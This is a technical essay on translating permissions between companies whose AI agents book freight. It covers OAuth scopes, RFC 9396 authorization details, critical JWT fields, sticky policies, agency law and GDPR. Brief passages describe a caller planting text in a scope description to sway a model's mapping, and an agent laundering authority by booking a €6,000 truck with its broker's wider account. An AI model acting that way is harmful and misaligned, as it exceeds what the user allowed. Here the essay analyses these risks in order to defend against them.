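Alder's agent may request a scope called "book" in its metadata file. At Alder, this scope lets an agent reserve a truck and change the pickup time, but at Cedar it lets an agent reserve a truck, dispatch it and accept cancellation charges. If Cedar's authorization server matches the scope by name and grants Cedar's version, Alder's agent can dispatch trucks, which nobody at Alder allowed.

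Different names can also mean the same thing. Alder's "track" and Cedar's "shipment status" might permit the same lookups. Shafiq, Joshi and colleagues, in *Secure Interoperation in a Multidomain Environment Employing RBAC Policies*, study both problems for roles, which are named bundles of permissions that go with a job. They recommend settling what each permission means before comparing roles.

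Even that may not be enough. In one of their examples, a city office has a senior clerk and a junior clerk, and a county office has a clerk and an assistant clerk. Both offices assign the same two permissions, one to the higher role and the other to the lower role. The county clerk can use both permissions directly, but the city's senior clerk has to switch to the junior role to use the lower role's permission. Software that treated the two higher roles as equal would give one of them too much access.

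### Safe translation

A translation is safe if the original permission already allowed every action that the translated permission allows. To check this, the actions under both permissions have to be described in terms the two companies share, such as "reserve one truck", because the meaning of "book" is in dispute.

A translation that allows nothing is always safe, so another goal of Cedar is to keep as much of the original permission as possible. How much it can keep depends on how the two permissions relate.

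| Cedar's permission, compared with Alder's | What Cedar can do |
|---|---|
| Allows the same actions | Grant it |
| Allows only some of Alder's actions | Grant it, and some of Alder's requests will fail |
| Allows all of Alder's actions and others | Split it or refuse |
| Shares some actions, but each also has its own | Split it or refuse |
| Shares no actions | Refuse |

The two versions of "book" have only the reservation in common. Cedar could create a new scope, "reserve", and grant it to Alder's agent. The method of Shafiq and colleagues does much the same with roles, moving the shared permissions into a new, lower role and linking only that role to the other organization. But every partner that defines booking slightly differently may need another Cedar scope, and somebody has to maintain them all.

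### Rounding €4,000

Amounts are hard to translate when scopes come in fixed tiers. Suppose Birch has booking scopes for up to €3,000 and up to €5,000, and Cedar has them for up to €2,500 and up to €10,000. Neither company has a scope that matches Maya's €4,000.

| Method | Maya's limit | At Birch | At Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round down | €4,000 | €3,000 | €2,500 |
| Round up | €4,000 | €5,000 | €10,000 |
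| Send the amount in its own field | €4,000 | €4,000 | €4,000 |

Rounding Maya's €4,000 limit down is safe, but Cedar would then refuse a €2,800 truck that she would have accepted. Rounding up allows the truck but also allows a price of €6,000, which is above her limit. Rounding to the nearest tier doesn't help, because €4,000 is exactly halfway between Birch's two tiers.

Each translation can also lose information that the next one can't restore. If Cedar added a €3,500 tier, it could round Maya's own figure down to €3,500. But if Cedar received only Birch's €3,000, it would still have to choose €2,500. It is better for each company to translate from the original amount, if it receives it.

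The safe direction to round a limit depends on whether it is a maximum or a minimum. If Maya required at least €50,000 of insurance and Cedar offered only €25,000 or €100,000, Cedar would have to round up to €100,000.

The companies can keep their tiers if they add a separate amount field. Cedar could grant the €10,000 scope and enforce the €4,000 limit given in the field, so the lower limit applies.

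Copying the number is still wrong if it means something different to the organization receiving it. If Maya's €4,000 limit includes Birch's €600 fee, Birch should send Cedar €3,400 as the limit for carriage alone. The separate field avoids rounding, but someone still has to subtract the fee.

### Claims transcription

In the chaining method described earlier, an authorization server may rewrite the claims it received, which Schwenkschuster and colleagues call claims transcription. This can happen twice between Alder and Birch, first when Alder's server writes the grant and again when Birch's server turns the grant into an access token.

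A server may change the claims in a grant to translate a user's identifier or to disclose less. For example, a bank may remove "account type: premium" before sending a grant to a payment company but leave in the customer's transaction limit. A server may also remove permissions, since a program may need only some of those the user has. In one example, a developer asks for read-only access to another company's service, and the first organization's server leaves "write" and "admin" out of the grant. The second organization's server may also copy claims from the grant into its own token.

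The bank example works because the bank removes the account type, which only describes the customer. If it had removed the transaction limit instead, the payment company might have approved any amount. Although deleting a permission narrows a grant, deleting a restriction widens it, so sending less data is not always the cautious choice.

Schwenkschuster and colleagues require a server to check that the scopes a program requests carry no more privilege than the token it presents. Alder's server can easily do this for its own scopes. But if the agent requests Birch's "standard booking" scope, Alder's server needs a table that lists what Birch allows under that scope.

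The specification leaves the format of rewritten claims to the parties. It says only that the server writing a claim and the server reading it should agree on its meaning, and that their access controls should be consistent.

Diaconu and colleagues' draft is stricter, saying that a server must not assume a claim means the same thing in another domain. Before accepting a credential, the server should verify that someone has explicitly mapped the foreign claims and scopes to local rules. The draft is meant to guard against "claim semantic drift", in which two domains interpret the same claim differently and reach a decision that neither intended.

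Cedar could meet this requirement with a table that maps Alder's "book" to Cedar's "reserve". But if Alder later removes reservations from its "book" scope, Cedar's table becomes unsafe even if Cedar changes nothing. Each entry therefore needs to record which version of Alder's definition it relies on and a date for checking it again.

### Structured authorization details

A scope is just a string, so it can't easily hold a price, a route and a number of trucks. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, published as RFC 9396, define the structured authorization details that an ID-JAG grant can contain. These can express a request such as "transfer €45 to Merchant A". A freight version might look like this:

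```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "https://freight.example/booking",
  "actions": ["reserve", "dispatch"],
  "locations": ["https://booking.birch.example"],
  "shipments": 1,
  "maxTotal": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "4000.00"}
}]
```

Only "type" is required, and its value determines which other fields may appear. "Actions" and "locations" are common fields that any type can use, while "shipments" and "maxTotal" are invented for this example. The type's name is a web address that its designer controls, so two industries won't accidentally choose the same one.

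Each object is a request for every combination of the values in its common fields, so an object with two actions and two locations covers four combinations. If Alder wants quotes from two booking sites but reservations at only one of them, it has to send two objects, because a single object would also include permission to make reservations at the other site.

The authorization server must refuse a request that contains an unknown type, an unknown field or an invalid value. This is a good rule for restrictions. If Alder adds a field that forbids subcontracting and Birch's server doesn't support it, the server returns an error, and the two companies learn that they need to discuss the field.

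Diaconu and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite for the credentials in their draft: recipients should log claims they don't recognize but otherwise ignore them. This makes the format easier to extend, and ignoring an unknown claim is harmless if the claim grants a permission. But if the claim forbids subcontracting, the recipient has dropped a limit. A compromise would be to mark restrictions as claims that recipients must understand, and let them ignore only unmarked claims.

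A safe translation needs a way to decide whether one request covers more access than another, but RFC 9396 doesn't define a standard one. In one of its examples, "write" also includes "read", but another service might treat the two as separate. The RFC advises against relying on a simple comparison of the JSON objects in the two requests in most cases, so the designer of each authorization details type has to supply the rule for comparing them.

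For the booking type above, the rule could be fairly short. A new request is no wider than the approved one if:

- every action and location in it was in the approved request
- it asks for no more shipments
- its maximum is no higher and in the same currency

Birch could run this check in a few lines of ordinary code. If the type changes, the rule has to change too. For example, a field for minimum insurance would need the opposite comparison.

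The type also doesn't settle what "maxTotal" includes. Each authorization server controls how it interprets a type, so Birch's might count the broker's fee while Cedar's doesn't. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) points out that RFC 9396 defines no metadata to describe the types, so programs depend on agreements made elsewhere. The draft would let a program look up a type's description and would standardize the error for a request with too little detail. With a good description, Alder's agent could learn that "maxTotal" is required, but it would learn whether the total includes the fee only if whoever wrote the description had specified that.

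### How reasonable links create new access

So far, each translation has involved one request moving in one direction. But companies that work together often link their systems in both directions, and links that look reasonable separately can together grant access that nobody approved.

Gong and Qian, in *The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation*, set two conditions for connecting systems. Under the principle of autonomy, anything one system allows internally must remain allowed after the connection. Under the principle of security, anything a system forbids internally must remain forbidden, even by an indirect route. Gong and Qian allow new access between systems unless someone has explicitly prohibited it.

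Their example is a merger. In a research organization, Alice may read Bob's files, but Bob may not read hers. In the company that buys it, Diana is secretary to Charles, a vice president, and may read his files. The merged company adds two links: Charles may read Alice's project papers, and Bob may read Diana's. Each link is ordinary for a merged company, but together they let Bob reach Alice's papers through Diana and then Charles, which breaks the research organization's rule.

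To find such problems, software represents every permission as an arrow and follows the arrows to find who can reach what. It then compares the result with each system's original rules. Gong and Qian show that the number of steps grows at most with the cube of the number of people or roles. For 300 roles, that is about 27 million basic steps, which is very little for a computer.

Repairing a bad set of links is much harder. Removing all of them always works but ends the cooperation. Finding the largest set of links that is still secure is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. With 40 proposed links, there are about 1.1 trillion possible combinations. Unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt, no fast method can guarantee a solution within a fixed number of links of the best one.

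An administrator can quickly find an acceptable set of links by adding them one at a time and skipping any that would break a rule. The result is secure, and adding any of the skipped links would break a rule, but an early link may have blocked two more useful ones.

These results hold for a very simple model, in which everyone owns one file and permissions never change. *Computational issues in secure interoperation* (Gong and Qian, 1996) found the problem undecidable in a more general setting, so no program can solve every case. Real arrangements are more complicated than the simple model because they involve prices, time limits and agents that delegate to each other. Cedar should keep its links simple enough to check, even if it could express more.

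The shape of the network can make this easier. Gong and Qian prove that if systems form a star or a tree and each linked pair is secure, the whole network is secure. Birch's clients and carriers form a star with Birch in the middle, so Birch can check each partner separately. If Alder also opens a direct link to Cedar, the three companies form a ring and the guarantee no longer holds. Someone then has to check all three together, but the companies may not want to show each other their internal rules.

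### Role mapping between domains

Shafiq and colleagues apply the same principles to two county offices. The treasurer's office has a tax collection clerk and a junior clerk with fewer permissions. The county clerk's office has a property tax clerk. To share records, the offices give the junior clerk the property tax clerk's permissions, and give the property tax clerk the tax collection clerk's permissions. As a result, the junior clerk gets the tax collection clerk's permissions through the other office.

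Their example contains another violation, in which no junior employee gains a senior role. The treasurer's office doesn't let one person assess taxes and send the bills at the same time. A manager takes on the billing role, which is allowed, but the manager's own role also brings the assessment clerk's permissions through a link to the county clerk's office and back. A check that looked at one permission at a time would miss this, because the manager could properly have used either permission alone.

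Shafiq and colleagues choose which links to remove with integer programming, a mathematical method for finding the best combination of yes-or-no decisions. The software maximizes the access people have across offices while respecting the security rules. It can give some kinds of access more weight, and it can let an office give up a little of its internal access, up to a preset limit, in return for more sharing. Cedar would have to decide how many of its own dispatchers' permissions to give up for easier work with Birch, and many companies would probably not give up any.

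In *Secure Collaboration in Mediator-Free Environments*, Shehab, Bertino and Ghafoor (2005) object to central solutions like Gong and Qian's optimum because someone has to see every organization's rules and redo the calculation whenever a member joins, leaves or changes a policy. The result can also be unfair, since removing one link may cut off one organization's users without affecting the others' access.

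Instead, they keep all the links and check each request as it arrives. Each request lists the roles the user has acquired since the session began. An organization refuses if the user already holds one of its roles and asks for one that doesn't rank at or below that role. It also refuses if the two organizations have no such link or if a role on the list is barred from the requested one.

In the county example, the junior clerk's request would come back to the treasurer's office with "junior clerk" already on the list, so the office would refuse to grant the senior role. A property tax clerk who started work in the other office could still use the same link, because the list would contain no lower treasurer's role.

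Neither office has to know the other's internal rules, but the list has to be genuine. An intermediary could defeat the check by removing "junior clerk", so Shehab and colleagues add signatures to the path. The verified actor chains described earlier could do part of this, but they name agents and would need a way to include roles. The list also shows each organization where the user has been, which a broker may want to hide.

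These papers are mostly about people who gain access through badly chosen links. A later section covers authority laundering, in which someone gets a more powerful agent to act for them.

### Vocabularies that a whole sector shares

If every carrier used the same booking permissions, Cedar wouldn't need a separate table for each partner. Banking and health care have partly standardized their permissions.

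The UK's competition authority ordered nine large banks to fund a body to write common open banking standards. A customer's consent can list permissions such as "ReadBalances" and "ReadTransactionsDetail", and a budgeting app can use the same terms at different banks. Payments were a good place to start because banks already had common formats for amounts, currencies and account numbers. Lodderstedt and colleagues use a payment as their main example, with separate fields for the amount, the recipient's name and the account number.

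SMART on FHIR does something similar for health apps. FHIR, a health data standard, defines record types such as "Patient" and "Observation", and SMART builds permissions from them. The scope "patient/Observation.rs" lets an app read and search one patient's observations, such as blood pressure readings. An older version of SMART wrote this as "patient/Observation.read". The newer version defines how the old names correspond to the new ones, so developers can tell that "read" included searching.

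Both sectors agreed on the data before the permissions, and in both, governments pushed large organizations to take part. For example, US rules require certified health record software to offer an interface based on SMART. A freight association could write a booking vocabulary, but it would struggle to make a large carrier replace a working system.

A common vocabulary also has to allow for choices that the program can't make in advance. An app may ask to read a medical record without knowing which one. In an example by Lodderstedt and colleagues, the user picks the record while approving the request, and the authorization server adds the record's number to the permission. Birch could use the same method for a booking reference. But adding details can widen a permission, so the definition of each permission type has to specify which fields the server may fill in.

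Diaconu and colleagues propose a common agent credential with four required claims: the agent's ID, its type, its scopes and the domain that issued the credential. They also suggest five levels of data sensitivity, from "public" to "regulated". The credential would let Cedar find Alder's scopes in a predictable place but wouldn't define what they mean, so Cedar would still have to map the values to its own rules.

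Even a small vocabulary is hard to use consistently. The draft's sample credential leaves out the required claims for scopes and issuing domain and lists "authorizedCapabilities" instead, so a server that followed the draft's rules would reject it. The sample is an illustration in an early draft, but companies that write their own credentials could easily make the same mistake.

### When a language model writes the permission

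Alder's agent has to turn Maya's sentence into authorization details, and a language model is well suited to that. It can recognize that "no more than four grand" and "max €4,000" probably mean the same thing. A model could also read Alder's and Cedar's documentation and suggest which scopes correspond.

The result may be correctly formatted but wrong. Maya said not to reveal the customer's name to anyone except the broker. The booking type above has no field for that restriction, so a model that fills in the available fields will leave it out. Birch's server will still accept the object because every field is valid.

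Ordinary software can catch some mistakes by rejecting unknown fields and comparing the request with Maya's permanent rights at Alder. If she may spend up to €5,000 per order, the software will stop a request for €40,000. But it won't stop a €4,500 order she never asked for, because the amount is within her limit and only her instruction shows that she didn't request it.

Alder can therefore show Maya the fields before signing them, using fixed sentences instead of a summary by the same model: "One shipment. At most €4,000, including the broker's fee." It can also test the permission on sample bookings. A booking at €4,000 should pass, but one at €4,001 or for a second truck should fail.

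An overall accuracy figure can hide the errors that matter most. For example, a model tested on 1,000 instructions might get 980 right, make 15 permissions too narrow and make five too wide, for an accuracy of 98%. Alder will probably hear about the 15 because a booking fails and somebody complains, but it may not hear about the five until an agent uses the extra permission. A test should count the two kinds of error separately, and Alder should use the number of permissions that are too wide to decide whether to let the model work without a person checking.

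Cedar has less reason to use a model while a request is waiting. The model might map Alder's "book" to "reserve" on Monday and to Cedar's own "book" on Tuesday, and a caller could put text in a scope's description to influence the choice. Cedar can have the model draft the mapping table, an employee correct and approve it, and ordinary software apply it. If a scope has no approved entry, the software should refuse it and prompt someone to add one.

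## Deciding which upstream restrictions the receiver must honor

Maya told her agent to keep the customer's name from everyone except the broker. The booking permission in the last section had no field for that instruction. Alder could add one and Birch could update its software to read it, but Birch would still have to decide whether to follow the instruction.

Maya's instruction is an upstream restriction, a limit that the originating user or an earlier organization sets and intends to apply at later steps. Signatures and encryption can help enforce some restrictions more than others, as her three limits show.

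### Built-in limits, conditions and later duties

| Kind of restriction | Maya's example | What cryptography can do | What still depends on the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in limit on what a token permits | One shipment | Stop the caller from changing the limit | Counting bookings |
| Condition to check before acting | At most €4,000, including Birch's fee | Show who supplied the evidence and when | Looking at the evidence and adding up the figures |
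| Duty about later conduct | Keep the customer's name from the carrier | Prove that the receiver got the instruction | Obeying it |

Cedar's authorization server can give Birch's agent a token for one booking. If the agent changes the token's booking limit from 1 to 2, the signature no longer matches and Cedar's booking system rejects the token. Cedar has good reason to run this check because the limit also protects its own trucks.

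The price is harder to check. Before accepting Cedar's €3,400 quote, Birch has to add its own €600 fee and compare the total with Maya's limit. Alder can ask for both figures in signed form, but the signatures would prove only that each company stated its figure, not that Birch's agent added them before booking or that no other charge was coming.

To protect the customer's name, Alder can encrypt the request so that only Birch can read it and sign the restriction so that nobody can alter it. But once Birch's software has decrypted the request, "Dorval SA" is ordinary text, and a dispatcher at Birch can read it to Cedar over the phone. Alder's signature would help only afterward, as evidence of what Alder told Birch.

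Some duties that apply after access is granted can be turned into conditions on access. In a mailing-list discussion at OASIS, the standards body behind the access-policy language XACML, one participant considered the common requirement to destroy data after 30 days. A system could approximate it by refusing all access after that date, but this works only inside the system that applies the rule, so a copy in somebody's email would survive. XACML cannot carry out other duties, such as displaying a logo.

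Alder can make its own duty almost a built-in limit by sending less information. Maya allowed the broker to know the customer's name, but Birch may need only "customer 0417" to get a quote.

### Fields that a recipient must understand

Birch's software can't obey a restriction that it skips as an unknown field. Under the must-understand rule mentioned in the last section, the sender marks certain fields, and a recipient that doesn't recognize a marked field must reject the whole message.

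Each extension to an X.509 certificate is either critical or non-critical, and non-critical is the default. Cooper et al. require software to reject a certificate with a critical extension that it doesn't recognize or can't process. The software may ignore a non-critical extension that it doesn't recognize, but it must process one that it does.

Signed JSON has a similar rule. Alder could put this header on its signed order:

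```
{
  "alg": "ES256",
  "crit": ["https://freight.example/no-disclosure"],
  "https://freight.example/no-disclosure": ["customer-name"]
}
```

The "crit" line lists the fields that the recipient must understand. If Birch's software doesn't support "no-disclosure", it must treat the signed order as invalid. If Alder leaves out the "crit" line, the same software must ignore the restriction, according to the rule quoted in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*.

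The "crit" line covers only fields in the header. Prices and other terms usually go in the body, where recipients of JSON Web Tokens can normally ignore claims they don't understand. Alder and Birch would therefore need a header field that makes the restrictions in the body compulsory too.

Several widely available programs haven't followed the rule, which dates from 2015. In a test described in Mondoo's security advisory *GHSA-hm7r-c7qw-ghp6*, the JavaScript library fast-jwt accepted a token that listed a critical policy requiring a second login factor, even though the library didn't support that policy. The Python library Authlib accepted a critical field with the made-up name "bork", according to Miggo's *CVE-2025-59420*. It also accepted a critical "cnf" field, which ties a token to a key, without enforcing it. If a company runs services in several programming languages, one service could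 then reject a token that another accepts. In March 2026, the Linux company SUSE was adding a test to its copy of another Python library, PyJWT, to check that it rejects unknown critical fields. Birch can run the same test by sending its own systems a token with an invented critical field.

Even correct software can reject a message only after receiving any secrets in it. Alder's request contained both the customer's name and the restriction, so Birch's software would have the name even if it rejected the request. Alder should send the restriction first and the name only after Birch accepts the restriction.

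The rule also covers only one step. Birch can understand "no-disclosure" and still write Cedar a new grant without it. Reece requires a mark on actions that need human approval, and this mark is meant to survive such rewriting. An organization that doesn't recognize the mark must treat the action as unauthorized, because otherwise the newest mark would be the weakest. Two outside systems don't yet carry the mark down the chain. Their designs differ, so Reece suspects that the existing token formats are the cause.

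Marking everything critical isn't a solution. Cooper et al. warn that critical extensions can make a certificate unusable outside the community that defined them. If Alder marked its preferred invoice layout as critical, carriers would reject valid orders, and someone would probably disable the check.

### Attaching rules to data

A sticky policy is a set of machine-readable rules that stays attached to the data it governs. *CamFlow* (2015), a paper on data sharing in cloud services, describes the original scheme by Casassa Mont and colleagues. For the customer's name it would work as follows:

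1. Alder encrypts the name and attaches the rule "do not disclose to the carrier".
2. Birch receives the package but can't read the name.
3. Birch asks a trusted authority for the key and agrees to enforce the rule.
4. The authority releases the key, and Birch decrypts the name.

This solves the ordering problem, because Birch must accept the duty before it learns the name. Its agreement may also help establish a contract between the data's owner and the service that uses it. After the fourth step, though, Alder depends on Birch's honesty and the quality of its software. *Towards Accountable Management of Privacy and Identity Information* (Casassa Mont, Pearson and Bramhall, 2003) describes its approach's protection as "strong but not impregnable". *Sticky Policies* (Pearson and Casassa Mont) presents such mechanisms as an addition to contracts.

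Usage control tries to cover what happens after the fourth step. In *Usage Control Specification, Enforcement, and Robustness*, Akaichi and Kirrane (2022) explain that ordinary access control gives the owner no say over data once the recipient has it. Under usage control, a system keeps checking the rules while the recipient uses the data and can withdraw access if a condition stops holding. In one of their examples, a marketing company may download people's electricity data but must delete it within 10 days.

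The system can enforce restrictions on how data is used only if it controls the software that handles the data. Birch could use a booking program that shows Dorval's name to one dispatcher, blocks copying, and hides the name after delivery, but the dispatcher could still photograph the screen.

A recent implementation has the same boundary. *Beyond Centralized Policy Decision Points* (Nazir, Rehmani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several independent servers check a sticky policy each time somebody requests a medical record. A sample policy lets a doctor read an MRI record in the hospital between 08:00 and 18:00 if there is valid consent and the user's risk score is low enough. In the security tests, four of seven servers had to approve. The system never released the record when the researchers made up to three servers sign false approvals, and it refused requests whenever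 fewer than four servers were reachable. Decisions in these tests took about 25 milliseconds or less on average.

This is good evidence that a break-in at one or two servers doesn't necessarily expose the data. But Nazir and colleagues assume that the policy's issuer, the program that counts the approvals, and the organization that stores the data are honest. They also make no claim about what a doctor does after reading a record. They cite a 2025 US investigation in which someone used a medical practice's legitimate login to open a patient's file. The patient later heard from a person who had photographs of her printed records and a video of the electronic ones.

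In CamFlow, a cloud platform labels data and controls where it may flow, so the data's owner has to trust the platform but not every program running on it. If Birch ran its agent on such a platform, the platform could block anything labeled "Dorval" from going to Cedar. Birch would have to choose a platform that Alder trusts, and someone at Birch could still give Cedar the information by phone.

*An Audit Logic for Accountability* is based on the view that active enforcement is infeasible in many settings. Its system lets parties pass on data with usage policies. It doesn't force them to comply, but an auditor can later ask them to justify what they did. The auditor needs secure logs, which would show that Birch's agent had sent the name to Cedar but wouldn't include a conversation in the parking lot.

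### When a limit affects a contract

Since no program can make Birch fulfill a later duty, Alder may need to rely on the law. Alder's legal position depends partly on agency law, which covers people and companies (agents) that act for others (principals). Here the agent could be Birch, the company, rather than its software.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the main US rules. A Restatement is an influential summary of court-made law, not a statute. A Dutch or French court could reach a different result in a case about a truck going from Rotterdam to Lyon.

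An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants. It has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes it is authorized and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. Apparent authority can bind the principal even if the agent broke its instructions.

For example, Alder might tell Cedar that Birch books trucks on its behalf, but privately limit Birch to €4,000. If Birch then books a truck for €4,500, Alder is probably bound, because Cedar had no reason to suspect a limit. If Cedar had received a signed order stating the limit, it would have had what lawyers call notice, and could hardly claim that it reasonably believed Birch could spend more. Notice generally includes facts that a party had reason to know, so Cedar may not be safe even if its software was set to discard unfamiliar fields and dropped the limit. This last point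 is an inference from the general rule, and no court appears to have settled it for agent messages.

If Alder has never communicated with Cedar, Birch's claim to represent Alder isn't enough. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction for US federal courts, says that apparent agency can never arise solely from the alleged agent's acts. An order that Alder signed would be better evidence. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) similarly argues that a verifiable record of delegation reduces the need to rely on apparent authority.

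Two other rules matter to companies that hide clients or cancel tokens:

- If Birch acts for Alder without telling Cedar that it has a client, Alder can't use its private instructions to Birch against Cedar. Cedar may assume the authority that an agent in Birch's position would normally appear to have.
- If Alder withdraws Birch's authority, Birch's apparent authority lasts until Cedar can no longer reasonably believe in it. Alder should therefore tell Cedar as well as Birch.

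*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains why outsiders get this protection. If principals always won, they could keep the profitable contracts their agents made and disown the bad ones, and nobody could safely deal with an agent.

### When the receiver owes Alder a duty

The rules on authority decide whether Alder has to pay for the truck. They don't, on their own, make Cedar keep a secret.

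An agent does have that duty under the Restatement, which requires it to follow the principal's lawful instructions and not to pass on the principal's confidential information for its own purposes or anyone else's. If Birch acts as Alder's agent, it would break this duty by giving Cedar the name to get a better price. Some brokers instead buy and resell transport on their own account, and then the duty has to come from their contract with the client.

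Cedar would owe Alder the same duties if it were a subagent. A subagent is someone an agent appoints to do part of what the agent agreed to do for the principal. The subagent also becomes the principal's agent, and the appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. Birch may appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so.

An ordinary carrier like Cedar probably isn't a subagent, because agency requires the principal to have a right of control, and Cedar sells transport and runs its trucks as it sees fit. A second broker that Birch hires to handle Alder's order would fit the definition better. If Cedar owes a duty of confidentiality, it is more likely because it agreed to one, for instance in a clause that Alder required Birch to pass on.

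### Why software doesn't fit neatly

Agency law assumes that agents are legal persons. Kleinberger (2011) writes in a textbook that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, and Powell notes that the Restatement treats programs as instruments of whoever uses them. On this view, Birch's software is Birch's tool, so when the software discloses something, Birch has disclosed it.

A US appeals court took a similar approach on 4 August 2026 in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. According to the law blog internetcases, the court treated the person using Perplexity's AI browser as the one who accessed Amazon's website, and the browser as a tool. The blog describes the decision as narrow. It concerned laws against unauthorized computer access, so it doesn't decide whether a company must honor a booking its software made by mistake.

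We have to guess how courts would apply the rest of agency law to a call between two programs. A court might treat the client file that Alder publishes for its purchasing agent as a statement by Alder about that agent's authority, or as technical data. It might find that Cedar had notice of a limit that only its language model had read. It might treat passing a task from one company's program to another's as appointing a subagent, or as an ordinary purchase.

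In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) raises related questions about AI subagents, such as whether they should report only to the AI agent that created them or also to the human behind it. He finds some guidance in the common law but considers questions of information, authority and loyalty new in this setting.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, advise against applying agency law directly. They use it to identify harms and look for engineering that prevents them, such as restricting what a program can do through the interfaces it calls. They also want developers to train AI agents to respect duties of loyalty, a subject that *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) considers underdeveloped in computer science. For Birch, restricting the interface is more dependable than training. If the tool that its agent uses to contact carriers has no field for the customer's name,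 and ordinary software removes the name from any free text, a misled language model has fewer ways to disclose it.

### Personal data under Article 28

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has firmer rules for personal data. Under the GDPR, the controller is the party that decides why and how to use the data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf.

Article 28 requires a binding contract or other legal act between the controller and the processor. The processor may use the data only on the controller's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise, and must tell the controller immediately if it thinks an instruction breaks data protection law. It needs the controller's specific or general written authorization before it brings in another processor, often called a sub-processor. If the authorization is general, the processor must announce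 changes so that the controller can object.

The first processor must also impose the same data protection obligations on the sub-processor by contract. If the sub-processor fails to meet them, the first processor remains fully liable to the controller. A restriction is therefore supposed to keep applying each time the data is passed on, which is what Maya wants for the customer's name.

Article 28 may not cover the name "Dorval SA", however, because the GDPR protects information about identifiable people and Dorval is a company. The name and phone number of Dorval's warehouse manager are personal data, so if Alder is the controller and Birch its processor, Birch needs Alder's authorization before it lets another processor handle them. But a broker or carrier that decides for itself how to use contact details is a controller for that use, and must follow the GDPR's general rules instead of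 Alder's instructions under Article 28.

AI agents make the rule on sub-processors easy to break. If Birch's agent sent the manager's details to an outside translation service while arranging the shipment, Birch would probably have brought in a new sub-processor, even though no employee had chosen one. This too is an inference, because the article was not written with such choices in mind. Birch can avoid the problem by limiting its agent to services that Alder has authorized. A signed A2A message might count as a documented instruction, but it wouldn't replace the contract.

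### Cedar's freedom and Maya's reliance

Cedar can fairly object that it never promised Maya anything. If every field in an incoming message were binding, any shipper could forbid subcontracting or demand a €10,000 payment for a late truck by writing it in the message. Restrictions can also conflict with Cedar's obligations, as when a client wants all records deleted on delivery but tax law requires Cedar to keep its invoices for years. And Cedar needs to be able to plan its work without studying the private instructions of people it has never met.

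Maya can argue that she released the name because of the limit. If Birch could take the name and drop the limit, she would have been better off not using a broker's agent. She also can't protect herself later, because she doesn't know which companies her order will reach.

Both concerns can be met if the receiver may refuse the work but may not accept it while silently discarding a restriction it has seen. Cedar can offer different terms, and Alder can accept them or find another carrier. This rule doesn't help with limits that never reach Cedar. Whoever left them out should usually bear the loss, because Cedar had no chance to object.

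### Accept, narrow, ask or refuse

Birch should settle Maya's confidentiality limit before its agent contacts any carrier, because it can't take the name back afterward. It has four possible responses:

- **Accept** if the restriction is clear and Birch can comply. Birch records the limit, keeps "Dorval SA" out of everything its agent can send to carriers, and confirms this to Alder.
- **Narrow** the job if Birch can do only part of it within the limit. Its agent could collect quotes for a refrigerated load from Rotterdam to Lyon without giving a delivery address.
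- **Ask** if the restriction is unclear or conflicts with something the job requires. Birch pauses the task and sends Alder a specific question.
- **Refuse** if Birch can't comply and Alder won't change the limit, or if the order contains a critical restriction that its software doesn't recognize. Birch should then delete the name where it can.

Here Birch can narrow the job at once, but it has to ask before booking. The CMR convention, a treaty on international road freight, requires the consignment note to list the name and address of the consignee, who receives the goods. If the load is going straight to Dorval, Cedar will need the name that Birch has promised to withhold. The street address alone might identify the customer.

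When Birch asks Alder, it could offer Maya three choices. She could let Birch give Cedar the name only for the transport documents. She could send the load to an independent warehouse in Lyon, which would be the consignee, and arrange the last few kilometers separately. Or she could cancel.

If she chooses the first, Birch should get Cedar's agreement to the new limit before sending the name. Cedar then has to make the same decision. It can accept if its own driver will make the trip. If it plans to use a subcontractor, it should ask whether that company may see the documents. If the answer is no and Cedar has no truck of its own, it should refuse.

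Birch should also ask whether it may give the name to its cargo insurer. Alder's agent had reworded Maya's limit to cover only the carrier, and Maya can correct the mistake if the question reaches her.

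## Refusing requests that borrow wider permissions

Birch can break Maya's limits even when it intends to follow them, because its agent books trucks with its own permissions. Suppose Cedar has given Birch a standing account for orders of up to €50,000. Alder's agent can't find a cheap truck for Thursday and asks Birch for a faster one at €6,000. Maya allowed €4,000, and her own limit at Alder is €5,000, so she couldn't have approved this truck even if asked. Birch's agent books it through the account anyway, and Cedar's software accepts the order because it is under €50,000.

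Birch's agent is a "confused deputy" here because it used its own authority for a requester who lacked it. If somebody sent the request through Birch's agent to get around the limit by using its wider permissions, that is also authority laundering.

### Hardy's compiler

The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so it could save usage statistics there. The same directory held Tymshare's billing file.

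Customers could specify a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them specified the billing file. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the debugging output overwrote the billing data.

Hardy explains that having the compiler reject certain file names doesn't work well, because some people might have legitimate access to files in that directory, the billing file wasn't the only sensitive one, and somebody would have to update the list of rejected names for every new file. The code that wrote the output was correct at first, and became unsafe when Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. Birch's booking software could become unsafe in the same way when Cedar raises its account limit.

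Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own permission and the customer's, with no way to indicate which it was using for a given file. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Birch would need one source for each of its 300 clients and another for itself.

Hardy preferred capabilities, each of which identifies a particular thing and gives permission to use it. The customer would hand the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it. For Maya's order, Birch's agent could hold a token that names the order and permits one truck at up to €3,400, which is her limit minus Birch's €600 fee. If the agent had to present that token instead of the account login, the €6,000 booking would fail.

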